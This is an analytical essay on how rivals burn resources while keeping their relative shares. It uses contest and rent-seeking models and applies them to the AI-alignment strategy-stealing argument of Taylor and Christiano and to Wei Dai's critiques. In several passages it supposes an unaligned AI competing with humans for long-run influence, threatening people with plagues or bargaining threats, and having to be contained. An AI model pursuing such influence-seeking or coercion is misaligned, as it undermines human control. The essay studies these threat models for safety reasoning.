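# Competitive resource burning: how rivals can keep their shares and still lose value

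## Keeping a share while losing value

Competitive resource burning is the loss that rivals bring on themselves when each spends mainly to cancel out what the others spend. Economists study it as part of the theory of conflict and of rent-seeking, which is effort to capture wealth instead of creating it. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, grouped together military combat, election campaigns, industrial disputes, lawsuits and sibling rivalry. In all of them, each side's effort works against the other's, so the rivals can all end up poorer with their relative strength unchanged.

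Suppose two rivals each hold 100 units of resources. At first, each spends 10 units on guarding against the other and has 90 left for whatever it cares about. Then one raises its spending to 40. The other doesn't dare stay at 10, so it also raises its spending to 40, and now each has 60 left. Each still holds half of the total but has a third less to use than before.

In this example, a group's relative share stays at one half while its realized value falls. Relative share is the fraction of all resources or influence that the group holds. Realized value is what the group achieves, by its own standards, with the resources left after competitive spending, which is spending whose main effect is to offset what rivals spend. The burned fraction, the part of all resources that competitive spending uses up, rises from 10% (20 of 200 units) to 40% (80 of 200).

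### The accounting

One line of arithmetic connects these quantities:

realized resources = relative share × total × (1 − burned fraction)

With the numbers above, the value falls from ½ × 200 × 0.9 = 90 to ½ × 200 × 0.6 = 60. The share stays at ½, so the whole loss comes from the last factor dropping from 0.9 to 0.6.

This is a simple version of a formula that economists use in contest models, where each rival's share of a prize depends on its effort relative to the others'. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, describe two parties who divide their resources between arms and useful production and then compete for everything produced. To find each party's expected payoff, they subtract both sides' arms from total resources, then multiply the result by the fraction of output that survives the fighting and by the party's chance of winning. With 200 units of resources,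 80 units of arms between the two sides, no destruction and a chance of one half, the payoff is again 60. Hirshleifer pointed out that the chance of winning the whole prize can also be read as a share of it. The expected amount is the same either way, but anyone who dislikes risk would prefer a sure half of 120 to a coin toss for all of it.

The middle number in their formula also matters. Rivalry can make the rivals more likely to destroy what they are competing for. When it does, the identity must include another factor, the probability that the total survives. If the larger arsenals in the example carry a 10% risk of a war that leaves nothing, the 60 units each side has left have an expected value of 54.

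Rivals who avoid the destruction of a fight can still burn resources preparing for one. Garfinkel and Skaperdas compare two parties who expect to fight with two who expect to settle peacefully and divide output according to the strength of their arms. In their model, both pairs build the same quantity of arms, because arms determine the terms of a settlement just as they would determine the outcome of a war. Settling avoids the destruction but recovers none of the resources spent on arms, so a long peace is poor evidence that rivals are burning little.

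The identity is simplest when every rival burns the same proportion of what it holds. Suppose two rivals hold 150 and 50 units and each burns 40. They keep 110 and 10, so the smaller rival's share falls from a quarter to a twelfth even though both burned the same amount. When rivals are unequal, the share in the identity has to be the share of what is left, and rivals who want to keep their shares have to burn the same proportion of their holdings, not the same amount.

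Resources are also only a stand-in for value. The identity gives the resources a group has left, but how much value the group loses depends on what it wants. A community that wants a quiet life on a modest income may hardly notice losing a third of its resources. A group whose only project needs 70 units loses all it cared about when it drops from 90 to 60.

### Falling compared with what

"Losing value" can mean that a rival ends below today's level, or below a level it could have reached. Both happen in the worked example. With growth, a rival can end above today's level but still below the level it could have reached.

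Suppose the total doubles from 200 to 400 units while the burned fraction again rises from 10% to 40%. Each rival now has 120 units to use, up from 90, so anyone comparing living standards over time would see no loss. But if the burned fraction had stayed at 10%, each would have 180 units, so the extra burning leaves each rival with a third less than it could have had.

Nordhaus and Tobin (1972) raised a similar concern in *Is Growth Obsolete?*, which asked how well gross national product, then the standard measure of a country's output, tracked its people's welfare. They observed that American defence spending rose from $0.5 billion in 1929 to $50 billion in 1965, and thought it obvious that the value of the nation's security had not risen in step. International relations had worsened and military technology had changed, so a given level of safety cost far more, yet the national accounts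 counted every extra dollar as output. Spending that they considered a regrettable necessity, with no direct benefit to households, rose from 8% of national product in 1929 to 16% in 1965. Households were still plainly better off in 1965 than in 1929, so anyone who looked only at that trend would miss the doubling.

Their 16% includes commuting, sanitation and road maintenance as well as defence and police. It does not measure the burned fraction, because some of this spending, such as building sewers, is not meant to offset a rival's spending. The method still applies, which is to subtract the spending that people would gladly do without if circumstances allowed and look at what is left.

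The condition "if the circumstances allowed it" matters, because a loss against what was attainable exists only if the alternative was possible. If no agreement to stay at 10 units could have held, then keeping half required 40, and the missing 30 was not an avoidable loss. Nordhaus and Tobin accepted that people may well be better off with defence spending than without it, given the threats they face. They also held that a disarmament agreement which raised consumption by 10% would be worth just as much as new industrial processes that raised it by the same amount. Both points are right, since each side's spending can be a sensible response to the other's even though both would gain if they could spend less together.

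### What rivals spend on

Competitive spending comes in four main kinds, and most real rivalries mix them.

Security spending protects what a group already holds. A cyclist buys a heavier lock, the thief buys a longer bolt cutter, and the cyclist then buys an even heavier lock. Resource burning can also spread among people who have no quarrel with each other, because a thief who gives up on one bicycle may try the next one, whose owner then needs a heavier lock too.

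Arms give a group the power to take, threaten or strike back. The standard case is two neighbouring countries that each add a tank brigade in answer to the other's. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) estimates that world military spending rose for the eleventh year in a row in 2025, to $2,887 billion, or 2.5% of world output. Unlike a stronger lock, which threatens no one, a neighbour's tank brigade gives a country a reason to buy its own. Plenty of equipment falls between locks and tanks, and a government that buys it for defence cannot easily prove that to the country next door.

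Persuasion is an attempt to influence whoever makes a decision. In a lawsuit, each side hires a more expensive lawyer because the other side has. The judge hears better arguments from both sides but may well reach the same verdict as with two cheaper lawyers. Lobbying, election campaigns and much advertising work similarly.

Hedging is spending resources or holding them back in case a rival does something it hasn't yet done. Suppose two shop owners on the same street each keep a large cash reserve to survive a price war with the other, and no price war comes. Hedging is the least visible of the four because the money still exists, but while the owners hold it in reserve, they lose the chance to use it to widen their shops or pay their staff more. Unlike a fired shell, the cash might still be used later if the rivalry ended.

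### Spending that leaves something behind

Some of what rivals spend against each other benefits other people. In *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025) define conflict as any interaction in which the parties choose costly inputs that work against one another. They call it "pure conflict" when those inputs also bring no benefit to third parties. A football match is a conflict but not a pure one, because the crowd gets a better match when the teams try harder. The same is true of two employees competing for one promotion, since their employer gets the extra work.

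Some cases fall in between and are harder to judge. Litigation and lobbying can help reveal the truth, which benefits people outside the dispute. They can also obscure it. Skaperdas and Vaidya cite the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, whose lobbying deliberately produced misinformation. Military research has given civilians the internet and many of the technologies in a smartphone.

Such by-products are subtracted from the burned fraction, so they reduce the loss but rarely cancel it. If each rival's 40 units of arms spending yields civilian technology worth 5 units to it, each has a net loss of 35 units and the equivalent of 65 to use instead of 60. The by-products are a poor justification for the rivalry because, as Skaperdas and Vaidya argue, the same money spent directly on civilian research would probably have produced at least as much civilian technology, without making war more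 likely or more destructive.

A rough test of whether spending merely offsets a rival's is whether the result between the two sides would stay the same if both cut their spending together. For two equal litigants or two equal armies, it would. Skaperdas and Vaidya note that the parties could in theory spend nothing and reach the same outcome. National accounts can't be used for this test because they count both lawyers' fees as output, whether or not the fees affected the verdict.

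### Why the share is not enough

An AI has intent alignment if it tries to do what the person or group it serves wants. This does not make the AI wise or the people it serves peaceful. In the 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares the arrangement to hiring a security guard to watch over one's children: the guard does the work, the parents' values direct it, and the children are what the parents value. To extend the comparison, even a perfectly loyal guard's wages are money that the parents cannot spend on the children. Two rival governments, each with an AI that serves it faithfully, have the same reasons to arm as before, and more capable help in doing so.

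The question of burned value arose in debates about AI because of the strategy-stealing assumption. Some researchers argue that people with aligned AI could copy any strategy an unaligned AI might use to gain long-run influence, and so keep their share of that influence. The assumption covers only shares, the first term of the identity, and critics asked what happens to the rest.

The formal version of the argument uses unit-sum games, which Jessica Taylor defines in *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. Each player chooses an action and receives a share of at least zero, and the shares always add up to one, whatever the players do and whatever the state of the world. Subtracting the average share from each player's result gives the more familiar zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is always another's loss.

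Shares of influence add up to one by definition, so any rivalry looks unit-sum when only the shares are recorded. The two rivals with 100 units each keep their shares of one half, while the amount each can use falls from 90 units to 60. Whether the real world is close to unit-sum therefore depends on how much of the total the players can burn or destroy, and on how much they care about what they lose.

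Wei Dai, in *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists*, objects that technological races are obviously not zero-sum, that large wars could ruin much of what is at stake, and that a race to settle space could use up a good part of the prize. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, answered that once alignment is essentially solved, the situation is mostly unit-sum for people who care mainly about the long run, with a few exceptions such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical physical event that would destroy everything it reached. Their disagreement is less about definitions than about how much would be burned. Greenblatt expects the fraction to be small even without negotiation, and Dai does not.

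Competition is negative-sum, in Carlsmith's sense, when it leaves every participant worse off than some available alternative would have. The fall from 90 units each to 60 each qualifies if both rivals could have kept their spending at 10. A fall in the total is not enough by itself. Suppose one rival spends 40 while the other spends 10, and the first uses its advantage to seize 50 units. The aggressor ends with 110 and the victim with 40. Their total has fallen from 180 to 150, but the aggressor is better off than it was at 90. Now suppose the victim could have handed over 25 units at the start, with both sides still spending 10. They would have ended with 115 and 65, which both prefer to the result of the fight. If such a deal was available, the fight was negative-sum. Without any such deal, the fight was still wasteful, but the aggressor was right by its own standards to want it.

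Carlsmith distinguishes this kind of loss from one in which groups with good values lose ground because those values put them at a disadvantage, and complains that writers on the subject often conflate the two. In the identity, the first kind of loss comes from a rise in the burned fraction and the second from a fall in the relative share. A group can suffer both. If its share falls from a half to a third while 40% of the 200 units burn, it has 40 units left of the 100 it began with.

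## What the strategy-stealing argument says about waste

The strategy-stealing argument began as a response to the problem that an AI working for people who haven't settled their beliefs or decided what they want might lose ground to an AI with fixed goals. In *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf*, Jessica Taylor looked for a way to gain power for such people without working out what they think.

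In Taylor's example, the sun will turn either green or blue in ten years. Nobody knows which, and people buy solar panels to suit the colour they expect. An AI that buys panels for an undecided user can match the mix everyone else is buying. If 60% of all panels absorb green light, it spends 60% of the user's panel budget on green panels and 40% on blue. The user then produces the same percentage of the world's energy whichever colour the sun turns.

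The AI has protected the user's relative share by copying. Taylor expected the same to hold for the resources of space, where humanity's percentage should end up close to its percentage of power when settlement begins. The exception is if something like a severe nuclear winter has damaged the world so badly that nobody can settle space at all. Taylor's reasoning covers damage only when it puts all of those resources out of reach, and not, for example, a rivalry that uses up a third of them.

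### Taylor's two theorems

Taylor then worked out how much a group can secure by copying. The game is unit-sum and also symmetric, meaning that players who swap actions also swap shares, so nobody has a built-in advantage. Players can form coalitions, whose members choose their actions together and may randomize jointly.

One theorem shows that, for any number of players, there is a symmetric game in which any coalition of more than half of them can take nearly everything. In this game, each player names one of k actions, and those who named the most popular action split the prize equally. The coalition picks an action at random, and all its members name it. An outsider who doesn't know the pick has a 1 in k chance of matching it, so with 100 actions the outsiders together can expect at most 1% of the prize. Since no strategy protects the minority in this game, no general recipe can protect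 a minority's share.

The other theorem is the basis of the strategy-stealing argument. Suppose a coalition has at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number greater than 1. For any plan the others follow, the coalition has a plan that gives it at least (k − 1)/k of the shares on average, whatever the unknown facts turn out to be.

The proof can start with 100 players, 99 of them in the coalition and one outside. The coalition learns the outsider's strategy, including the odds of any random choices, and each member follows that strategy independently. Because the game is symmetric and all 100 players now use the same strategy, they all have the same expected share. The shares add up to 100%, so each player expects 1% and the coalition expects 99%. If the outsiders are ten players acting together among 1,000, the coalition divides into 99 groups of ten, and each group copies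 the outsiders' joint strategy.

Taylor considers the objection that a small group can spy on a large one more easily than the reverse. Spying would ruin the majority's plan in the popularity game, because outsiders who learned the majority's pick would name the same action. Copying is safer because it requires secrecy only within groups the size of the opponent's.

The guarantee rises in steps, and a coalition whose size falls between two steps can lose part of its share. A coalition with 60% of the players is guaranteed only one half, the level for k = 2, and a game with five players shows that it can't always do better. Each player picks red or blue, and those who picked the less popular colour split the prize. Two allies pick one colour each. If the other three all pick the same colour, the ally who picked the other colour wins everything. If two of the three pick one colour and the third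 picks the other, the third player and an ally get half each. So the three, who are 60% of the players, can never get more than half the prize, even though none of it is burned.

Copying a strategy is also harder in the real world than in a game. Taylor concedes that the best way to gain resources depends on circumstances such as location. Two companies can't open the same mine, for example. A coalition would have to copy its rival's general method of turning circumstances into resources, and Taylor leaves open how anyone would identify that method.

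### The same proof with a shrinking total

Taylor's games are defined so that the total is always one. Suppose instead that some actions destroy part of the prize, while the game stays symmetric. The copying plan still makes all 100 players expect the same amount, so the coalition still expects 99% of the average total. But the proof no longer guarantees a minimum for that total.

Suppose each of the 100 players starts with 1 unit, and the outsider spends 0.4 units on arms. If each of the other 99 does the same, the players burn 40 units in total. The coalition still holds exactly 99% of what remains, 59.4 of 60 units, but it has 40% less to use. Most of its arms are also aimed at its own members, because each of the 99 is copying a player who arms against everybody.

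Economists who study imitation have found the same separation between shares and amounts. *Unbeatable Imitation* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010) examines a player who copies the opponent's last move whenever that move earned the opponent more. It tracks the difference between the two players' payoffs, which is always zero-sum because one player's lead is the other's deficit, even when the original game is an arms race. In many kinds of games, including arms races and rent-seeking, the paper finds that even an opponent who foresees the imitator's every move can gain only a limited lead.

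They illustrate this with the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 3 points. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. If both go straight, each gets 0. The imitator starts by swerving. An opponent who cares only about being ahead goes straight and leads by 4 to 1. The imitator then goes straight in every later round, and so does the opponent, since swerving would give back the lead. After ten rounds the score is still 4 to 1. Two drivers who always swerved would have 30 points each, so the imitator is only 3 points behind the opponent but 29 points short of what it could have had.

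An opponent who wanted points instead of a lead would keep swerving, and neither driver would lose anything. The waste from copying therefore depends heavily on what the rival wants.

Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2013), in *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?*, extended the result to players who always repeat the opponent's last move. The games in which such a player can't fall far behind include standard common-pool games, where two users draw on one resource. A fishing fleet that matches its rival boat for boat will keep its half of the catch even as the fish run out. One exception is rock-paper-scissors, where an opponent who knows that the player will copy their last move can win every round. Taylor's coalition avoids this problem because it copies the rival's plan, including the odds of each move, without waiting to see the move.

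### Christiano's premises about the total

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano applies Jessica Taylor's theorem to the real world. He supposes that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%. Suppose the humans split into 99 groups, each of them as good at gaining influence as the AI. All 100 players are then in the same position and can expect equal amounts, which leaves humans with 99% of all influence.

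This works only if the strategy-stealing assumption holds, meaning that a human group of similar size can match whatever the AI does to gain influence. People don't yet know what they want in the long run, so the influence has to be flexible enough that they can decide later how to use it.

The name comes from game theory, where a standard proof shows that in certain games the second player can't have a guaranteed way to win, because the first player could have used it too. The argument doesn't require actual spying or stealing. Christiano explained to commenters that an aligned AI would search for good strategies in the same way as an unaligned one. Both might make the same investments and put the profits into different bank accounts.

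So far the argument concerns only how much influence each actor holds. Christiano says the long-run outcome also depends on which outcomes are attainable, and he relies on two premises to set that second factor aside.

Christiano expects groups with different preferences to approach efficient outcomes eventually, meaning outcomes that no change could make better for everyone. He reasons that people would agree to any change that suited everyone better, but adds that this isn't obvious, because bargaining can fail. In a comment on the essay, Wei Dai replied that the premise amounts to assuming that coordination is easy, at least in the long run. He thought it could well be hard, especially on a cosmic scale.

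The word "eventually" is a further weakness. An agreement is efficient if it makes the best use of what exists when the parties reach it. Two rivals who burn 80 of their 200 units and then make a perfect peace will divide the remaining 120 efficiently. To save the 80, they would have to agree before spending it, and expecting them to reach an efficient agreement eventually is no reason to think they would agree that early.

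Christiano's other premise is that human actions barely change which outcomes are attainable, because what is attainable depends mostly on distant stars that nobody can yet influence. He allows for two exceptions, extinction and the speed of settling space. He treats speed as minor because decisions made today might move the date of settlement by decades, while astronomical events take billions of years.

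This premise is a much stronger defence against waste on Earth than the other one. The Milky Way has more than 100 billion stars, so rivals who squandered half the resources of the solar system would barely reduce the long-run total, provided someone could still settle the rest. But the premise doesn't cover what rivals might burn while competing for the stars themselves, since by then those resources are within reach. It also offers little to people who care mainly about life in this century, because for them Earth's resources are most of the total.

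### Eleven ways to fail

Christiano lists eleven ways in which the assumption could fail. Most of them change who holds influence and leave the total alone.

| Failure | How it works | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment | People can build smart AI but can't direct it at what they want | Share |
| Value drift over generations | Later generations want different things from earlier ones | Share |
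| Other alignment problems | Institutions that pursue simple metrics outcompete those with subtler aims | Share |
| Human fragility | An AI threatens people with plagues or ruined ecosystems that would not harm it | Share, plus the cost of protection |
| Persuasion as fragility | A rival changes what people want, and their AI follows | Share, plus the cost of isolation |
| Asymmetric persuasion | Simple ideologies win converts more easily than complex values | Share |
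| Value-sensitive bargaining | A minority threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half | Share, and the total if it carries out the threat |
| Recklessness | Groups that don't mind losing the world take profitable risks with it | Share and total |
| Short-term unity and coordination | AIs with simple goals cooperate efficiently while humans fail to | Share, and the total if humans fight one another |
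| Simulations | Civilisations may exert influence from inside simulated worlds | Neither, in any obvious way |
| Other preferences | Humans spend on the present while an AI spends only on the future | Share of long-run influence |

Only bargaining and recklessness directly threaten the total. Christiano is unsure how serious the bargaining problem is but could imagine it being a big deal. He worries less about recklessness, because he thinks extinction is much easier to cause on purpose than by taking risks. Alignment failure, which he considers the most important, affects only shares.

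A group can also lose share without any waste. Christiano imagines an AI with 1% of resources that spends everything on influencing the future, while humans spend only a tenth of their 99%. The AI might then end up with about 10% of long-run influence. Humans would lose some influence over the future, but they could use the other nine tenths of their resources for other things, so their realized value might not fall.

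By contrast, when humans fail to coordinate, they can waste much of what they have while their share barely changes. Suppose human groups start with 99 units and burn 40% of them fighting one another, while the AI starts with 1 unit and burns nothing. Humans are left with 59.4 units, but their share falls only from 99% to 98.3%. When one side starts with nearly everything, its share is a poor measure of waste, and someone watching only the balance between humans and AI would conclude that almost nothing had happened.

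Ordinary matched spending, in which two equally capable rivals burn the same proportion of their resources, isn't on the list as a separate failure, and shouldn't be, because each rival has successfully copied the other. Carlsmith illustrates the assumption with a utilitarian, who wants as much wellbeing as possible, and an AI that wants only paperclips. The two behave identically until the end, when one makes happy minds and the other makes paperclips. Carlsmith leaves open whether they fight ruthlessly or cooperate before then, since they stay level either way.

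Burning could itself shift the shares in one situation, where a group has what Carlsmith calls "locust-like" values and prizes growth and the consumption of resources for their own sake. Such a group might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. A rival that wanted to use the galaxy couldn't copy this without giving up what it was competing for.

### Whether the argument concedes the loss

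People credit the strategy-stealing assumption with three different claims: that groups keep their shares, that the total survives, and that the outcome is good. Taylor proves that a large enough coalition can keep its share in symmetric games, and Christiano proposes that something close to this holds in the world. Taylor builds the survival of the total into the definition of the game, and Christiano supports it with premises about bargaining and distant stars, so neither derives it. A good outcome requires that groups keep their shares, that the total survives, and that people use their influence well. Christiano told Wei Dai that he worries about people who don't understand or care about the long-term future, and about AI giving them new ways to ruin it.

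The argument therefore doesn't establish how large the loss will be. Someone can consistently believe that humans will keep 99% of all influence and that rivalry will burn half of everything, or only a millionth of it. Christiano evidently expects the loss to be small, but his reasons have nothing to do with copying, and a reader can accept the assumption about shares and still reject those reasons.

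In an exchange below Christiano's essay, Wei Dai noticed that people switch between these claims. Wei Dai first objected that the assumption seemed more like a goal, something people should try to make true. Christiano answered that he had meant it as a premise for other arguments. For example, someone might argue that a method of building AI would lead to an acceptable outcome if the assumption holds. He agreed that the goal of making the assumption true needed a better name. Wei Dai then pointed out that the assumption as written guarantees only a similar amount of flexible influence, while an acceptable outcome also depends on what the universe is like and what people value. Wei Dai admitted to having switched between the two meanings too, and wrote that they might need separate names.

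The complaint is correct, and the burned fraction is one of the things lost in the gap. Christiano's answer still explains why he could leave it out. A loss that takes the same fraction from everyone doesn't affect whether an alignment method puts its users at a disadvantage against unaligned AI, though it matters a great deal for how well the future will go.

Christiano thinks the assumption isn't really true but is a good enough approximation to act on, so long as people then study the ways it could fail. The page lets readers enter a probability that he is right about this. Of the 23 readers whose answers it shows, 19 gave 50% or less, and the median was 28%. These readers were forum volunteers, and the question was about influence, so even those who gave high probabilities weren't taking a position on waste.

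Christiano also thinks a large human coalition wouldn't have to rely on copying, because a majority can stop a minority from doing harm, which could use far fewer resources. If the AI spends 0.4 of its 1 unit on arms, humans who copy it in proportion spend 39.6 of their 99. If containing the AI takes ten times what it spends, humans spend 4 units and keep 95. But they can save this much only if they act together. In a comment on the essay, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah agreed that humans with aligned AI and 99% of resources would probably keep at least 99%, provided they "aren't infighting amongst each other". That 99% belongs to governments, companies and factions that already compete, and they could burn far more against one another than they would ever need to spend against the AI.

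## The case that rivalry burns a large part of the total

How much rivals burn depends on what they can win by spending more. Wei Dai, in his exchange with Ryan Greenblatt, argued that they can win a lot, because a group that uses up more of its resources can grab a larger part of the universe. He added that this matters even if rivals always negotiate to avoid the waste, because a threat to destroy part of the total can still affect who gets what.

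He illustrated this with a game between two players, A and B, at most one of whom can win. A gets 3 points for winning and 2 if B wins. B gets 3 points for winning and nothing if A wins. If both lose, neither gets anything. A moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives A a 60% chance of winning and otherwise makes both lose. If A passes, B has the same three options, and the button now gives B the 60% chance. If both pass, a coin toss decides the winner.

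B would press the button, because a 60% chance of 3 points is worth 1.8 and a coin toss is worth only 1.5. A can foresee this, so passing is worth only 1.2 points to A (a 60% chance of the 2 points A gets when B wins). Pressing is worth 1.8 and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders. Neither player destroys anything, but B is certain to win a game that a coin toss would have made even. A loses because it still gets 2 points when B wins, which gives it a reason to be careful that B doesn't have.

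The button game explains how a cautious player can lose influence, but not how much is wasted. Wei Dai had another model for calculating the waste.

### Two galaxies

Two players each own half of galaxy 1, and both want galaxy 2, which nobody owns yet. Each can use up part of its half on the contest, and its part of galaxy 2 equals its part of the combined effort. If A spends cA and B spends cB, A ends with

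(0.5 − cA) + cA / (cA + cB)

The first term is what A has left of galaxy 1, and the second is what A wins of galaxy 2. Each extra unit that A spends costs it one unit of galaxy 1 and gains it cB / (cA + cB)² units of galaxy 2. A should keep spending until the gain has fallen to the cost:

cB / (cA + cB)² = 1

B faces the same problem, so both spend the same amount, c. The condition becomes c / (2c)² = 1, which gives c = 0.25. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player can do better by changing only its own spending.

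Together the players burn half of galaxy 1, or a quarter of the two galaxies combined. Each ends with 0.75, with 0.25 from galaxy 1 and 0.5 from galaxy 2. If they had divided galaxy 2 evenly without a contest, each would have ended with 1.

The players can reach this result even if they start by spending almost nothing. Suppose B spends 0.01. A's best reply is 0.09, which wins 90% of galaxy 2. B's best reply to 0.09 is 0.21, A then replies with about 0.248, and spending settles at 0.25 each. Each change benefits the player who makes it. Spending nothing isn't stable, because a player whose rival spends nothing can take the whole galaxy with the smallest expedition.

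The result depends heavily on the rule for dividing galaxy 2. Only the ratio of efforts counts, so a player who sends two ships against one gets two thirds of the galaxy, just as it would by sending two billion against one billion. Economists like such rules partly because the answer doesn't change when they measure spending in cents instead of dollars. But as Corchón points out in *The theory of contests*, the rule has to jump at zero, where a tiny effort against none wins everything. Garfinkel and Skaperdas, in their survey, knew of no empirical estimates of these rules, even for ordinary conflicts. Wei Dai's model can't support much more than the intuition he said it was meant to convey.

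The prize in the model also has to be limited to the resources whose division depends on spending. Suppose nine tenths of galaxy 2 would be divided evenly whatever the players did, perhaps because each is closer to some of its stars. They would compete only for the remaining tenth. Each would spend 0.025, and the burned fraction would drop from 25% to 2.5%. Wei Dai accepted that making ships faster would eventually stop giving a meaningful advantage, but thought rivals could probably still gain by sending more colony ships and warships.

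He also suggested that the loss could be worse, because some ideas for using black holes imply that value grows faster than the mass and energy a group holds. If value grew with the square of resources, a player who ended with 0.75 instead of 1 would lose 25% of the resources but 44% of the value it could have had.

### The general contest

Wei Dai's rule for dividing the galaxy is the simplest case of a contest that the economist Gordon Tullock used to study rent-seeking, such as firms lobbying for a monopoly. In the general version, n rivals compete for a prize worth V. If rival i spends x_i, it gets a fraction of the prize equal to x_i^r / (x_1^r + ... + x_n^r).

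The exponent r measures how decisive the contest is. When r is 1, a rival that outspends its only competitor two to one gets two thirds of the prize. When r is 2, it gets four fifths, and when r is ½, it gets about 59%. When r is 0, spending has no effect, so nobody has a reason to spend.

The derivation follows the same steps as before. When all n rivals spend x, an extra unit of spending by one of them raises its part of the prize by r(n − 1)/(n²x). Multiplying by V turns this into a gain in resources, which has to equal the cost of 1:

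r(n − 1)V / (n²x) = 1

so each rival spends x = r(n − 1)V/n², and all of them together spend

total effort = r(n − 1)V / n

With two rivals, r = 1 and V = 1, the total is ½, as in the galaxy model. Corchón gives the general result and shows that each rival can expect to keep V(n − r(n − 1))/n². The table shows the percentage of the prize's value that rivals burn on average when they all have enough to spend what they want.

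| Decisiveness | 2 rivals | 3 rivals | 10 rivals | Very many rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | 25% | 33% | 45% | nearly 50% |
| r = 1 | 50% | 67% | 90% | nearly 100% |
| r = 1.5 | 75% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| r = 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Adding rivals raises total spending even though each rival spends less. In a contest with r = 1, two rivals spend 25% of the prize each, or 50% in total, while ten rivals spend 9% each, or 90% in total.

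The formula holds only while r is no greater than n/(n − 1), which is 2 for two rivals, 1.5 for three and about 1.11 for ten. Above that limit, it predicts that the rivals will spend more in total than the prize is worth, so any of them would do better to stay out. According to *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021), each rival's expected gain above the limit is actually zero, so together the rivals burn the full value of the prize on average.

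*Mixed equilibria in Tullock contests* (Ewerhart, 2014) calculates how two rivals would randomize their spending when r is above 2. At r = 2.5, each spends about 56% of the prize's value 89% of the time, and much less the rest of the time. Nearly 80% of the time, both choose the high amount and together spend more than the prize is worth. They accept this because, in the remaining cases, one of them often wins most of the prize against a rival that spent little.

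The formula assumes that all rivals choose at once, so when r = 1 it takes a great many of them to burn nearly the whole prize. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) shows that a small number is enough if rivals move one after another, though taking turns makes no difference when there are only two.

Identical rivals all lose from the waste, and Corchón notes that they would all be better off if somebody banned the contest. That isn't always true when one rival wants the prize much more than the other. With two rivals and r = 1, a rival that values the prize at more than about 2.4 times the other's valuation does better in the contest than in a coin toss, because the other spends little. The rival with the higher valuation would therefore reject a coin toss as a settlement, though it might accept a better offer.

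### When the money runs out

So far, the rivals have always had enough resources to spend as much as they wanted. The lecture notes *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* analyze what two nations do when they don't, in contests with r = 1. If the poorer nation has at least a quarter of the prize's value, each nation spends exactly a quarter of that value. If both have less than a quarter, both spend everything they have.

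Budgets greatly affect the burned fraction. Suppose two equal rivals start with one unit between them, as in the galaxy model, but the prize can be any size. "Everything" here means the starting unit plus the prize.

| Prize | Each rival spends | Total burned | Everything | Burned fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 1/6 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 1/3 |
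| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 1/5 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 11 | 1/11 |

A small prize isn't worth much spending, so the loss is small. As the prize grows, the rivals spend more on it, until at V = 2 they spend everything they own. Above V = 2, the loss stays at one unit while the total keeps growing, so the burned fraction falls.

The galaxy model, with its prize of 1, is therefore close to the worst case for two rivals. Under Christiano's premise about distant stars, rivals hold very little compared with the prize, so their budgets let them burn only a tiny fraction of the total in a single round.

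More rivals or higher decisiveness raise the peak, but the average loss within a single round can't exceed half of everything. No rival would enter a contest if it expected to lose more than it won, so on average the rivals can't spend more than the prize is worth. They also can't spend more than the one unit they hold. The worst case is a prize of 1, where they could burn 1 unit out of 2. Two rivals in Wei Dai's model would do this if r were 2, using up all of galaxy 1 to divide galaxy 2 evenly.

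When a prize is much larger than what the rivals have to spend, they can burn only a small fraction of the total, but this limit can disappear once they win the prize. Suppose two rivals compete for a prize of 10, divide it, and then compete for another 10. In the first round they burn the single unit they have between them. They enter the second with 10 units, enough to burn the 5 that the formula gives. After two rounds they have burned 6 of 21 units, or 29%. After ten rounds they have burned 46 of 101, and the fraction approaches one half as the rounds continue.

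Whether rivalry burns a large part of the total depends on how fast the prizes grow. If every new prize were ten times what the rivals held at the time, they would spend everything in every round and still burn only about a tenth of the total in the long run. Large losses come when rivals already hold a lot compared with what is left to win, and so have enough to fight hard over it.

In a series of battles for one prize, each battle brings the rivals closer to a single payoff instead of giving them new resources. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves that total effort in such a series stays below the value of the prize on average. The paper's upper limit on effort gets closer to the prize's full value as the minimum number of battles increases. The limit therefore doesn't rule out a long rivalry burning nearly all of that value, but it doesn't show that one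 would.

### The paradox of power

All these rivals were equal, so their shares could hardly move. When one rival is richer, the rivals may not keep their shares. Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, argued that poorer or smaller combatants often improve their position relative to richer ones, because they have more reason to fight hard and so put a larger part of what they have into the fight. The richer side improves its relative position only if the contest is decisive enough.

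In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's model of arms and production, the two sides compete for everything they produce, so unlike the owners of galaxy 1, neither has anything safe. If both are equally productive and neither runs out of resources, each puts an amount equal to r/(r + 1) of the two sides' average holdings into arms, however unequal those holdings are.

Suppose one side has 140 units, the other has 60, and r = 1. The average is 100, so each side puts 50 into arms. The richer side then produces 90 and the poorer produces 10. Since they are equally well armed, they split the 100 units of output evenly. The richer side's share falls from 70% to 50%, and the rivalry burns half of the combined 200 units. The poorer side's share rises by 20 percentage points, but it ends with 50 units, fewer than the 60 it started with.

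The two sides arm equally because they face the same choice at the margin. Moving one more unit from production to arms takes one unit out of the common pool and gives either side the same improvement in its odds. Arming with 50 units takes 36% of the richer side's resources and 83% of the poorer side's.

Being productive can reduce a side's share even more than being rich does. In the same model, a side that is better at producing gives up more output for every unit it puts into arms, so it arms less. With r = 1, a side four times as productive as its rival ends up half as well armed and gets only a third of the output. The group with the best use for resources may therefore not end up with them.

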